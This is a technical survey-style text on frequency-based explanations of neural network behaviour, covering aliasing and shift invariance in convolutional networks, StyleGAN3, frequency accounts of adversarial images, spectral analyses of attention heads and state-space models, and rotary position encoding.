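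The match is also incomplete, because the mouse cells are more selective than the artificial detectors, which combine a general high-frequency signal with a general low-frequency one. A cell's response fell to 74% when the neuroscientists replaced its preferred texture with one that suited another cell, and to 55% when they replaced the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs.

Less is known about how the mouse cells arise. In InceptionV1, the weights show that each detector draws on the same two groups of texture neurons. Ding and colleagues had a partial equivalent of those weights in MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with a map of the connections between its cells. Across 706 connected pairs, the receiving cell tended to tolerate more variation than the sending cell, by 0.16 on their index. The difference was 0.14 for neighbouring cells that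 could have connected but did not. This fits the old idea that cells build tolerance by combining simpler inputs, though the gap between the two figures is small and only 19 sending cells contributed to it. To show that mouse cells work like the artificial detectors, someone would have to trace the inputs of a two-part cell and find one set that prefers fine texture and another that prefers smooth texture.

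## Aliasing and high-frequency explanations of image-network errors

Image classifiers can fail after changes that people hardly notice. A network's answer can change when an image is shifted by one pixel, or when an attacker makes tiny alterations computed to cause an error. Researchers have explained both kinds of error in terms of frequency. They used the theory of aliasing to explain the errors from one-pixel shifts, and its precise predictions mostly held. They also proposed that the attacks work because networks rely on high frequencies that people ignore, but later studies corrected much of that account.

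### The sampling theorem

Subsampling a series means keeping only some of its values at regular intervals, such as every second one. Take the alternating series

1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0

and keep the first, third, fifth and seventh values. The result is 1, 1, 1, 1. If the series moves along by one step, the same places hold 0, 0, 0, 0. Both results are constant, and neither gives any sign of the alternation. Engineers call this aliasing: a frequency too high for the new sampling rate turns up as a lower one, in this case as a frequency of zero. Wheels in films seem to spin backwards for the same reason.

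By the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, regular samples completely determine a signal if it contains only frequencies below half the sampling rate. Keeping every second pixel can therefore represent only frequencies below a quarter of a cycle per pixel, and the alternating series exceeds this limit at half a cycle per pixel. The standard remedy is to apply a low-pass filter before subsampling. A filter with weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 turns every value of the alternating series into 1/2. This removes the alternation before subsampling can alias it to a lower frequency, so the result is the same wherever the series starts.

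Most convolutional networks subsample several times. Without subsampling, a channel's activations move along with the image. If the network then averages each channel over all positions at the end, as many do, its output can't depend on where the object is, apart from edge effects. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, used the sampling theorem to prove that this remains true with subsampling, provided that each channel contains only frequencies below the Nyquist limit.

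Popular networks had no filters to ensure this, so the theory predicts that their answers will sometimes change when an image moves by one pixel. It also predicts that a shift by an exact multiple of the network's total subsampling factor will change nothing. That factor is 60 in the classifier InceptionResNetV2, so only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts meets this condition.

### Moving an image by one pixel

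Azulay and Weiss tested several classifiers on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They shrank each photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. One version of ResNet50 changed its answer for 29% of the images, and another version for 20%. When they used random crops, which look more like the training images, the networks in their comparison of software packages changed between 5% and 14% of their answers.

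The layer at which activations stop shifting with the image is better evidence for aliasing than a high failure rate, which could also mean that the networks are fragile in general. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) compared a VGG network's activations for an image and for shifted copies of it, layer by layer. Up to the first subsampling step, the activations shifted exactly with the image. After that step, they did so only when the image was shifted by an even number of pixels, and the required multiple doubled with each further subsampling step.

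Azulay and Weiss trained a network without any subsampling, the supposed cause of the instability. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten categories. The network's predictions were perfectly stable, and its accuracy of about 80% was similar to that of a matching network with subsampling. This solution takes too much computation for large images, because every layer has to compute its activations at full resolution.

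Azulay and Weiss found that training on randomly shifted crops protects networks against small shifts only when the test image resembles the training photographs. Photographers tend to center the subject and fill the frame with it. For images like these, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's answer, but for the least typical images the probability of a change approached 30%. Aliasing makes these errors possible, and the training images largely determine which pictures are affected.

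### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang applied the engineers' remedy, blurring before subsampling, to existing networks. Many of them subsample by max-pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each small window. Zhang split this into taking the maximum at every position and then subsampling, and put the blur between the two steps. For the series 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ordinary max-pooling in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a shift of one step it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur, the results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which still differ but now have the same average, 0.75.

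The table shows the effect of a five-point blur on ImageNet classifiers. Consistency is how often a network gives the same answer for two randomly shifted versions of an image.

| Network | Consistency, original | Consistency, blurred | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| VGG16 | 88.5% | 90.2% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| ResNet50 | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
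| DenseNet121 | 88.8% | 90.4% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| MobileNetv2 | 86.5% | 87.8% | 71.9% | 72.5% |

The theory predicts the rise in consistency but not the rise in accuracy, which surprised Zhang because blurring discards information.

*How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021) points out that convolutional layers can implement anti-aliasing filters, so networks could in principle learn to prevent aliasing themselves. But ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training images and does not directly reward stability. When Zhang let training adjust the weights of the five-point blur, accuracy on CIFAR-10 held steady but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%.

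The improvements on ImageNet are also fairly small. In the 2019 journal version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks and found that a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the answers for shrunken images. The blur is partly responsible, because the five-point filter still has a gain of 1/4 at the new frequency limit and so lets some aliasing through. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) therefore proposes a sharper cutoff, which keeps only the low-frequency components of the Fourier transform.

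Even a perfect filter would not be enough, because the networks are nonlinear. An example adapted from Azulay and Weiss shows why. Take a single 1 in a row of zeros, blur it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keep every second value. Depending on where the 1 was, the result is

0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0

Both add up to 8, as the theory requires. Now let a unit subtract 5 from each value and apply a ReLU. The results become

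0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0

and the sums no longer agree. The theorem's guarantee survives any number of further linear filters but not a ReLU, which puts sharp corners into smooth waves and so adds arbitrarily high frequencies.

### A generator designed around the theorem

In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), Karras, Aittala and colleagues at NVIDIA dealt with the nonlinear units directly by redesigning StyleGAN2, a network that generates photographs of faces and other subjects. In StyleGAN2's animations, hair and fur seemed stuck to the screen while the head moved beneath them. The researchers attributed this to aliasing. Faint traces of the pixel grid leak into the activations, and training amplifies them because the network can easily use them to position detail.

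StyleGAN3 treats each grid of activations as samples of a continuous signal. The network doubles the resolution before every nonlinear function to make room for the new frequencies the function adds, then applies a low-pass filter and reduces the resolution again. The design also required much stronger filters than those in common use.

To measure the result, they shifted the generator's input and compared the new image with a shifted copy of the old one. They expressed the agreement in decibels, where each additional 10 dB means a tenfold smaller mean squared difference. On a set of 70,000 face photographs, an adapted StyleGAN2 scored 13.6 dB and StyleGAN3 scored 61.2 dB, which means the difference was about 58,000 times smaller for StyleGAN3. Image quality hardly changed. The FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better), went from 2.70 to 2.79. StyleGAN3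 took 42% more computing time to train.

When Karras and colleagues removed the temporary doubling of resolution from a version that also handles rotation, its score fell from 66.7 to 40.0 dB. This is direct evidence that frequencies created by nonlinear units matter in practice. Besides aliasing, the random noise that StyleGAN2 added at fixed pixels gave the network information about position on the grid. Restoring this noise to StyleGAN3 lowered the score from 63.0 to 24.5 dB.

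An "alias-free" generator such as StyleGAN3 can pass the shift test and still produce artificial textures. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) describes banding on the skin in nearly every one of StyleGAN3's curated samples, a pattern that did not appear in StyleGAN2's. The cause of the banding is not clear, so it doesn't count against the theory.

*Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) takes the same principle further in image classifiers by replacing the usual nonlinear functions with polynomials. A polynomial of degree d multiplies a signal's highest frequency by at most d, so a known increase in resolution is enough to represent the result without aliasing, whereas no finite increase is enough for a ReLU.

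*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) presents a method that makes a network stable under shifts without keeping its signals below the theorem's frequency limit. The method chooses the sampling grid according to the activations. In the alternating series, one grid holds 1, 1, 1, 1 and the other holds 0, 0, 0, 0. A rule that always keeps the grid with the larger values returns the ones, however far the series has shifted. Aliasing still occurs, but it is the same for every shift.

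These fixes have not eliminated the problem in ordinary networks. *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* (2022) found that low-pass filters only partly restored consistency in networks that locate text in photographs, and *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks still struggle with small, realistic image transformations. Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, are also affected. They usually begin by cutting the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and computing one vector for each, which amounts to subsampling by a factor of 16. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, still presents texture sticking as the problem that StyleGAN3 set out to solve. Karras and colleagues left open whether transformer-based generators could be made to pass the same test.

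### The case for high frequencies in adversarial images

An adversarial image is an image altered, usually imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's error, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this many times while keeping the change within a fixed limit. Around 2019, a common explanation for these misclassifications was that networks learn faint, fine patterns that correlate with particular categories of photograph, and that attackers alter these patterns, which people overlook.

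Image networks can learn to classify photographs from high-frequency detail alone. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs with all but the high frequencies removed. The networks classified over 50% of the images correctly, although the remaining detail was nearly invisible to people. Because these networks had nothing else to use, the result doesn't show that a network trained on ordinary photographs depends on such detail.

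Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for evidence that image networks depend on high-frequency detail. They took a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and split test images into a coarse part, with frequencies up to 12 cycles per image, and a fine part with the rest. For some images, the network classified the fine part correctly and the coarse part incorrectly, although the coarse part looked almost the same as the original to people. However, they show only eight selected examples. New networks trained only on the coarse parts reached 75% accuracy on ordinary images, while those trained only on the fine parts reached 10%, the same as guessing.

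They also tried smoothing the first layer's weights, which should lower its gain at high frequencies and so protect the network. Smoothing raised accuracy under a standard attack from 0.3% to 8.6%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial images, reached 40.3% under the same attack and 70.7% on unaltered images. The smoothing test is also hard to interpret because the formula for the strongest smoothing, as published, changes more than the balance between high and low frequencies. It also makes the first layer's weighted sums nine times as large in uniform areas of an image.

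The frequency account did better with ordinary image damage. Yin and colleagues found that training CIFAR-10 networks with random noise raised their accuracy on images with impulse noise from 54% to 83%, but lowered it from 90% to 72% on images with artificial fog. Frequency can explain this, because random noise has a larger share of high frequencies than photographs do, while fog mostly affects low ones. The same reasoning suggests that training with low-frequency noise should help with fog, but when they trained with noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency, accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. The prediction may have failed because strength at each frequency leaves out how the waves line up with one another and with the picture.

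### What counts as high

Yin and colleagues doubted that adversarial changes to images are purely high-frequency. They found the changes that fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread about evenly over all frequencies. These changes were high-frequency only relative to photographs, whose energy lies mostly at low frequencies. The network was also sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies, so Yin and colleagues expected attacks restricted to low frequencies to succeed too. This would explain why JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, had failed as a defence.

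*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found that the frequencies in an adversarial alteration that most affect a network's output depend on the training dataset. For ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, these were high frequencies, as the popular account held, but for networks trained on ImageNet or a smaller version of it, they were low to middle ones. A different architecture gave the same results. Earlier researchers had reported that adversarial training shifts a network's reliance from high to low frequencies, but Maiya and colleagues saw this shift only on CIFAR-10.

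Part of an alteration's frequency content comes from the attack method. Many attacks change every pixel by the same amount, up or down depending only on the sign of the calculated effect. Taking the sign is nonlinear and, like a ReLU, creates new high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements with an attack that does not use the sign, and the differences between datasets remained.

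Another difficulty is that researchers had drawn the line between high and low frequencies by eye. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) criticised this practice in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* and instead divided the spectrum into bands of equal energy. This makes comparisons fairer, because if the bands had equal width, the lowest would contain most of the image's energy. They then removed one band at a time from the test images. On two sets of 32-pixel images, removing some of the higher bands reduced the networks' performance more than removing lower ones. On larger photographs of animals and faces, the lower bands tended to matter more. Relative to how much each removal distorted the image, the middle and higher bands had the greatest effect on all the image sets. Abello and colleagues suggested calling this a mid-frequency bias, and found no clear-cut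 evidence for or against a high-frequency bias.

What counts as a high frequency also depends on the size of the image. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and can hold at most 16 cycles across its width, while a typical ImageNet input is 224 pixels wide and can hold 112. A pattern of 16 cycles per image is therefore the finest possible detail in CIFAR-10 but rather coarse in ImageNet. Abello and colleagues thought image size played a significant role in their results. But when Maiya and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs and trained new networks on them, the difference from CIFAR-10 remained, so size can't be the whole explanation.

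Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, concluded that networks use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that the frequencies of adversarial alterations depend on both the dataset and the network's frequency bias, whereas Maiya and colleagues had attributed them to the dataset alone. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, likewise found that frequency sensitivity varies with the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

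### The frequencies that people and networks use

The popular account also assumed that people ignore the frequencies on which networks depend. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with critical-band masking, which the engineer Harvey Fletcher developed to study hearing. If noise in a frequency band makes a task harder, the observer must be using that band or at least be unable to ignore it.

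Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted grey, low-contrast photographs into 16 categories such as cat, chair and truck. The researchers added noise in one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide (its upper limit was twice its lower limit). For each band they found the strength of noise that reduced accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the results. The curve was 1.0 octave wide for people, while the networks' curves ranged from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to 6.0 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. These widths are approximate because the experiment used only seven bands and four strengths of noise, but every network had a much wider band than people.

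The networks' bands extended both above and below the human band. The popular account is correct that people ignore some high frequencies that affect networks, but they also ignore some low ones.

The results for adversarial training are harder to fit into a simple frequency account. Subramanian and colleagues compared copies of one architecture that had received different amounts of adversarial training. More training of this kind made the networks more resistant to attack, but it also widened their bands, moving them further from the human width. The researchers still suggest that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust. Networks with narrower bands did have more shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its outline rather than its texture, which offers some support for this idea. For resistance to attack, however, the adversarially trained networks suggest the opposite,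 and the study did not test the effect of narrowing a band directly.

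## Attention as a frequency filter

A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so its weighted sums have a frequency response. Attention heads also compute weighted sums, but with new weights for each input and position. Many papers nevertheless describe attention as a low-pass filter, and at least one plots its gain against frequency, as an engineer would for an amplifier.

### Why a filter has a frequency response

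The moving average changed the size of a wave but not its frequency, and the same holds for every system that is both linear and time-invariant. The proof is short if we write the wave as e^{iωn}, which packs a cosine and a sine of frequency ω into one expression. Delaying this wave by one step has the same effect as multiplying every value by the number e^{−iω}. In a time-invariant system, delaying the input delays the output by one step. In a linear system, multiplying the input by a number multiplies the output by the same number. The output y must therefore satisfy

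y(n − 1) = e^{−iω} · y(n)

Only multiples of the original wave do this, and we can write them as H(ω) · e^{iωn}. The magnitude of the complex number H(ω) is the gain at that frequency, and its angle is the phase shift.

The argument requires the system to be both linear and time-invariant. A ReLU is time-invariant, but it creates new frequencies because it is not linear. Reversing the sign of every second value is linear but not time-invariant, and it turns 1, 1, 1, 1 into 1, −1, 1, −1, which moves the signal from the lowest possible frequency to the highest.

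To see whether attention meets the conditions, we need to know where its scores come from. At each position, a head computes a query vector q and a key vector k from the residual stream. The score that position i gives to position j is

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. Researchers call this operation the softmax. Doubling the input changes the scores as well as the content that the head copies, so the head as a whole is not linear. It becomes linear if we hold the scores fixed and vary only the content. To be time-invariant too, it would need scores that depend only on the distance i − j.

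Even very simple attention can fail this second condition. Suppose a head in a language model, where each position can see only itself and earlier positions, gives equal scores to everything it can see. It then turns the series

1, −1, 1, −1 into 1, 0, 1/3, 0

The output is not a rescaled copy of the input, so no single gain describes the head's effect on the wave. Putting a 0 in front of the input 1, −1, 1, −1 changes the output to 0, 1/2, 0, 1/4, 0, whereas a time-invariant system would only delay the original output by one step, giving 0, 1, 0, 1/3, 0. The head is not time-invariant because it averages over more positions as the text goes on, so its effect on a wave depends on where the wave starts.

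A head that always copies from the previous position meets both conditions, except at the first position. It delays its input by one step, so its gain is 1 at every frequency. Attention can therefore have an exact frequency response without being a low-pass filter.

### The proof that attention is low-pass

In *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) wanted to explain why vision transformers stop improving as they get deeper. Other researchers had noticed that the vectors for different image patches become more alike from layer to layer, which is called oversmoothing. Wang and colleagues attributed oversmoothing to low-pass filtering.

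Wang and colleagues' proof starts from the fact that softmax scores are positive and add up to 1, which makes every output a weighted average of the inputs. If two positions hold the values 10 and 0, and their scores for themselves are 0.9 and 0.8, one round of attention produces 9 and 2, and a second round with the same scores produces 8.3 and 3.4. The difference is multiplied by 0.7 each round, and both values approach 6.67. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, something similar happens with any number of positions. Averaging leaves a constant pattern unchanged, and repeated averaging shrinks everything else toward zero. They also extend the result to layers with different scores.

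Engineers call the constant part of a signal its direct-current or DC component. Wang and colleagues define a low-pass filter as an operation that, applied over and over, drives the ratio of the remaining variation to the DC component towards zero. (A few inputs are exceptions. The values 1 and −2 in the example above shrink by 0.7 in each round, so their ratio never changes.)

This definition is much looser than an engineer's. It describes the effect of applying a head endlessly, so it covers a head that gives nearly all its attention to the previous position, even though a single pass through that head barely changes the strength of any frequency. It also counts all variation as high-frequency, including one slow cycle across the whole picture. Shuffling the patches would change the strength of the individual frequencies but not the ratio in the definition. The theorem is really about averaging,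 and it would also hold for items that have no order.

One round of attention can increase the variation between positions. Suppose four positions hold the values 1, 1, 1, 0. If the third attends almost entirely to the fourth and the others attend almost entirely to themselves, the result is close to 1, 1, 0, 0. The sum of squared deviations from the mean rises from 0.75 to about 1.

Wang and colleagues' own estimate of the smoothing rate allows for this. If V is the size of the variation, measured as the root of the sum of squares, then

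V_out ≤ √( n·e^{2α} / (e^{2α} + n − 1) ) · ‖W_V‖ · V_in

Here n is the number of positions, α is the largest absolute value of the scores before the softmax, and ‖W_V‖ is the largest factor by which the head's value matrix can stretch a vector. The square root always lies between 1 and √n, so the formula guarantees a reduction only if the value matrix shrinks vectors enough. For an image of 196 patches, ‖W_V‖ below 1/14 is always enough.

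Wang and colleagues took a trained 12-layer vision transformer, DeiT-S, and removed its residual connections, which add each layer's output to the residual stream. The variation between patches then decayed exponentially. They acknowledge that residual connections can keep this variation from vanishing, but argue that it must still become diluted because the connections amplify constant and varying parts alike.

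They also tested a remedy that splits the matrix of scores into a uniform average and a remainder, then scales the remainder by a factor learned for each head. The learned factors amplified the remainder, more strongly in deeper layers. This and a related method improved accuracy by up to 1.1 percentage points. The improvement fits the theory, although an extra adjustable factor in every head might help for other reasons.

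### Residual connections and value matrices

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, dispute the claim that dilution is inevitable. They study a simplified transformer with the same scores and weights in every layer:

X_new = X + A X H

The matrix X holds one vector per position, A holds the scores, and H combines the head's value and output matrices. Some patterns across positions pass through A changed only by a factor λ_A, called an eigenvalue, and H likewise has directions that it changes only by a factor λ_H. Each layer multiplies the combination of such a pattern and direction by

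1 + λ_A · λ_H

The constant pattern has λ_A = 1, while a varying pattern might have λ_A = 0.2. If λ_H is 0.5, each layer multiplies the constant pattern by 1.5 and the varying one by 1.1, so the constant pattern comes to dominate. If λ_H is −0.5, the factors are 0.5 and 0.9, and the varying pattern comes to dominate. With a negative λ_H, the head subtracts the average from the residual stream, which sharpens differences. Without the residual connection, the factors are λ_A · λ_H, and smoothing is guaranteed, as Wang and colleagues found.

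Dovonon and colleagues also measured the ratio of the varying part to the constant part in trained models. The table shows how much attention layers and feed-forward layers, the layers of neurons between them, change this ratio. A negative change means smoothing.

| Model | Training data | Attention layers | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | CIFAR100 (images) | −0.165 | +0.425 |
| ViT-S | ImageNet (images) | −0.123 | +0.175 |
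| ViT-B | ImageNet | −0.535 | +0.061 |
| DeiT-B | ImageNet | −0.961 | +0.258 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | +0.008 | +0.624 |
| DeiT3-L | ImageNet | −1.012 | −0.604 |
| Crammed BERT | The Pile (text) | +0.994 | +0.914 |

Attention smoothed the activations in five of the six image models and did the opposite in the one language model. Attention therefore tends to act as a low-pass filter in vision transformers, but it does not do so in every transformer.

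The theory of Dovonon and colleagues describes only what happens after infinitely many layers, and it leaves out the feed-forward layers and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector. When they forced λ_H to be negative or positive during training, the CIFAR100 model became sharper or smoother as predicted. The same change had little effect on this ratio in the ImageNet model and mixed effects in the language model.

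### Measuring a response that may not exist

The low-pass description remains popular. *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (2025) assumes it and builds a complementary high-pass filter by subtracting attention's response from that of a filter that passes everything. *FAiT* (2026), a design for forecasting time series, does something similar but replaces frequencies with the eigenvalues of the score matrix. The response at eigenvalue λ is then λ, which is true of any such matrix by definition and so isn't specific to attention. The eigenvectors also change whenever the scores do.

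*Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) repeats Wang and colleagues' split into a uniform average and a remainder, and describes the remainder as a high-pass filter. The remainder does remove a constant input, but in the example with 1, 1, 1, 0 it produces 0.25, 0.25, −0.75, −0.75. This output has a mean of −0.25, so the remainder has turned some of the variation into a constant, which a high-pass filter would not do.

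Such conversions between frequencies also affect the standard measurement. Wang and colleagues rewrite the score matrix A in terms of frequencies:

Λ = F A F⁻¹

where F is the discrete Fourier transform. Entry (i, k) of Λ gives the amount of input frequency k that comes out as frequency i. For a time-invariant filter on a series that wraps around at the ends, all the entries off the diagonal are zero, and the diagonal is the frequency response. For attention they are generally not zero. Wang and colleagues take the length of row i, the root of its summed squares, as the response at frequency i, and this lumps together contributions from every input frequency.

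Suppose four positions all attend only to the first one. A constant input comes through unchanged, so its gain is 1. But the first row of Λ is 1, 1, 1, 1, which has a Euclidean length of 2, because the head also converts other frequencies into a constant. For example, it turns the alternating series 1, −1, 1, −1 into 1, 1, 1, 1. This is the same kind of aliasing that occurs in a network that keeps only every second pixel.

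The low-pass responses that *Graph Signal Processing Meets Mamba2* reports are row lengths of the same kind. Mamba2 belongs to a family of state-space models, which carry a running memory h along the text. In the simplest case,

h_t = a·h_{t−1} + b·x_t

S4, an older member of the family, uses the same coefficients at every step, so its recurrence has an exact frequency response, which in this simple case is b/(1 − a·e^{−iω}). With a = 0.9, the gain for a constant input is 19 times the gain for an input that alternates in sign at every step. Mamba and Mamba2 compute their coefficients from each token, so the memory can fade quickly at one token and slowly at the next. The measured curves therefore describe average behaviour on particular texts.

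HADES, the redesign with more varied filters, has 59% as many parameters as Mamba2. Over three training runs, it averaged 42.4% on eight language tasks, compared with 42.1% for Mamba2, but it was worse at predicting text. This is a good result for a smaller model. It is weak evidence that Mamba2 needed high-frequency filters, though, because the redesign also changes how the model selects its filters.

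Attention may be better described by an older idea from image processing, filters whose weights depend on the image. *Revisiting Transformers with Insights from Image Filtering and Boosting* (Abdullaev, Tkachenko and Nguyen, 2025) compares attention with such filters, including the bilateral filter and non-local means. Non-local means replaces each patch with an average of similar patches from anywhere in the image. In the series 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, a low-pass filter blurs the step from 0 to 10, while a filter that averages only similar values keeps it sharp.

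Abdullaev and colleagues prove that a single attention head computes a weighted average of this general kind when its query, key and value matrices are identity matrices. Trained heads rarely meet this condition. They can learn to attend to tokens quite unlike the current one, and the comparison with denoising is then no longer useful.

### Bode plots of Momentum Attention

Bode plots are graphs of gain, in decibels, and phase against frequency. Maitra (2026), in *Momentum Attention*, uses plots of the gain to examine attention heads, but these are not ordinary heads. Maitra adds to each query a multiple γ of its difference from the previous query, and does the same for the keys:

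q̂_t = q_t + γ(q_t − q_{t−1})

This step is linear and time-invariant, so it has an exact frequency response:

H(ω) = 1 + γ − γ·e^{−iω}

Its gain rises from 1 for a constant series to 1 + 2γ for an alternating one. Maitra calls it a high-pass filter, although it boosts fast changes without removing the constant part.

The softmax that follows is not linear. Maitra handles this with small-signal analysis from electronics. A transistor distorts large signals but responds almost linearly to small changes around a steady operating point, so engineers routinely plot its frequency response for such changes. Maitra proves that if the keys and values are frozen, a small change in a query produces a proportional change in the head's output. The theorem is correct, and any smooth function has the same property. Maitra then concludes that a small sine wave added to the queries must come out as a sine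 wave of the same frequency.

That conclusion needs time-invariance as well, and the theorem does not provide it. As a model reads a text, each token adds a new key and a new value, so the proportion between input and output changes from position to position. For a query consisting of a single number (with √d = 1), the local gain at position t is the covariance between the keys and the values, weighted by the attention scores. Let the keys and the values both run 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, and let the query start at 0, so that the scores are equal. Adding the same small amount ε to the query at every position changes the outputs by

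0, ε, (8/9)ε, ε, (24/25)ε

The attention head produces a varying output from a constant input, so it creates new frequencies even though every position responds linearly to a small enough change.

If the context is frozen, with the same keys, values and operating point for every query, the change in output at each moment is the change in the query at that moment multiplied by a fixed matrix. This system has no memory, so it treats slow and fast waves alike and its Bode plot is flat. Under the theorem's assumptions, any slope in the plot must therefore come from the difference that Maitra added.

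Maitra's measuring procedure leads to the same conclusion. It feeds in a wave e^{iωt} and records the size of the attention score. In one dimension and before the softmax, an ordinary head's score between positions t and j is e^{iω(t−j)} times a constant, which has the same size at every frequency. Adding the difference to both queries and keys multiplies the score by |H(ω)|². For γ = 1, this factor runs from 1 to 9, so the measured response would slope across frequencies even before any training.

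Maitra reports a correlation of 0.94 between the measured and theoretical curves and calls the agreement near-perfect. But correlation is a weak test for two rising curves. Even a straight line has a correlation of 0.98 with 2 sin(ω/2), the gain of the difference on its own. When Maitra took the difference before the step that encodes position instead of after it, the correlation fell to 0.12. The order of the two operations therefore matters, but the designer chose that order. Probing trained heads without the added difference would be a better test of whether attention learns to filter by frequency.

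Maitra also interprets the results in terms of direct and alternating current, with slow "DC" signals carrying meaning and fast "AC" signals performing copying in a separate band. This separation rests on the assumption that meaning changes slowly from token to token. Within the head, the slow and fast terms are added into a single score for each pair of positions, so the softmax does not receive them as separate channels. When γ is above zero, the filter's gain is greater than 1 at every frequency except zero, so the filter adds signal energy, although Maitra argues that the design only redistributes it.

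The performance results are more convincing. Language models can complete a repeated sequence by induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. A standard transformer needs two layers for this, because one layer has to add information about the previous token to each position. In Maitra's tests with a small model, a single layer scored 98.7% on an induction task with the added difference and 12.4% without it. The improvement may have a simpler explanation than filtering: each key now contains the previous key, so one layer already has the information it needs. Adding neighbouring keys together would also supply this information, and a sum is a low-pass filter. Training a model with sums would show whether the improvement depends on the frequency response or only on access to the previous token.

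### How far local linearity reaches

Linearity alone does not produce a frequency response, but it still matters how large a "small" change can be. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, measured this in GPT-2-style models without Maitra's modification. They gave a model a list of countries and capitals ending in "The capital of Spain is". They then added a vector of varying size to the residual stream at the last token, after layer 7, and recorded how this changed the difference between the model's scores for "Madrid" and "London".

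Over the range shown, the effect mostly stayed within 20% of a straight line. Adding two vectors together produced roughly the sum of their separate effects, also mostly within 20%. Neither approximation held for larger changes. At other layers and tokens, predictions from the slope at zero were sometimes accurate and sometimes badly wrong.

This supports small-signal analysis, though a 20% error would be very large for an audio amplifier. The same experiments also provide evidence against time-invariance. A linear, time-invariant filter has the same impulse response whatever else is in the signal. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez traced how a local change spreads to later tokens, which is the transformer's version of an impulse response. The effect rose and fell with the period of the repetition in a repetitive prompt, but not in a varied one.

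### Rotary position encoding

Frequencies do have an exact place in many transformers, because the designers put them there. Attention by itself takes no account of word order. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) supplies it by splitting each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotating each pair by an angle proportional to its position. At position m, the pair (x, y) becomes

x′ = x cos(mθ_i) − y sin(mθ_i)
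y′ = x sin(mθ_i) + y cos(mθ_i)

Each pair i has its own rate of rotation, θ_i = c^{−2i/d}, as *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, where c is a constant chosen by the designer. When the head compares a query at position m with a key at position n, the two rotations partly cancel and only the distance between the positions remains. Before scaling and the softmax, the score is

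Σ_i |q_i| |k_i| cos( (m − n)θ_i + φ_i )

where φ_i is the angle between the two pairs before rotation. For a given query and key, the score is thus a sum of cosines of distance, at frequencies fixed in advance. These frequencies describe how a score depends on distance. They do not show that the head passes or blocks frequencies in the text.

With c = 500,000 and d = 128, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6.3 tokens and the slowest about every 2.6 million. A head can use the fastest pair to attend to the previous token by learning φ = −1, which puts the peak of the cosine at a distance of one. The cosine is almost as high at a distance of seven, so the head needs other pairs to rule that distance out. The slowest pair hardly turns over a thousand tokens, so it can compare the content of two tokens almost regardless of distance.

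*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found that the language model Gemma 7B used the highest frequencies in its rotary encodings to build attention patterns that depend on position. Overall, the model relied much more on the lowest frequencies, which the researchers suspected carried meaning.

Urrutia (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, reports a more direct test. In language models with rotary encoding, how strongly a head responded to position or to token identity corresponded closely to the frequencies it used. The study then controlled which frequencies heads could use on tasks that depend purely on position or purely on token identity, and performance changed accordingly. This fully tests the prediction, because the prediction specifies which frequencies a task needs and an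 experimenter can remove them.

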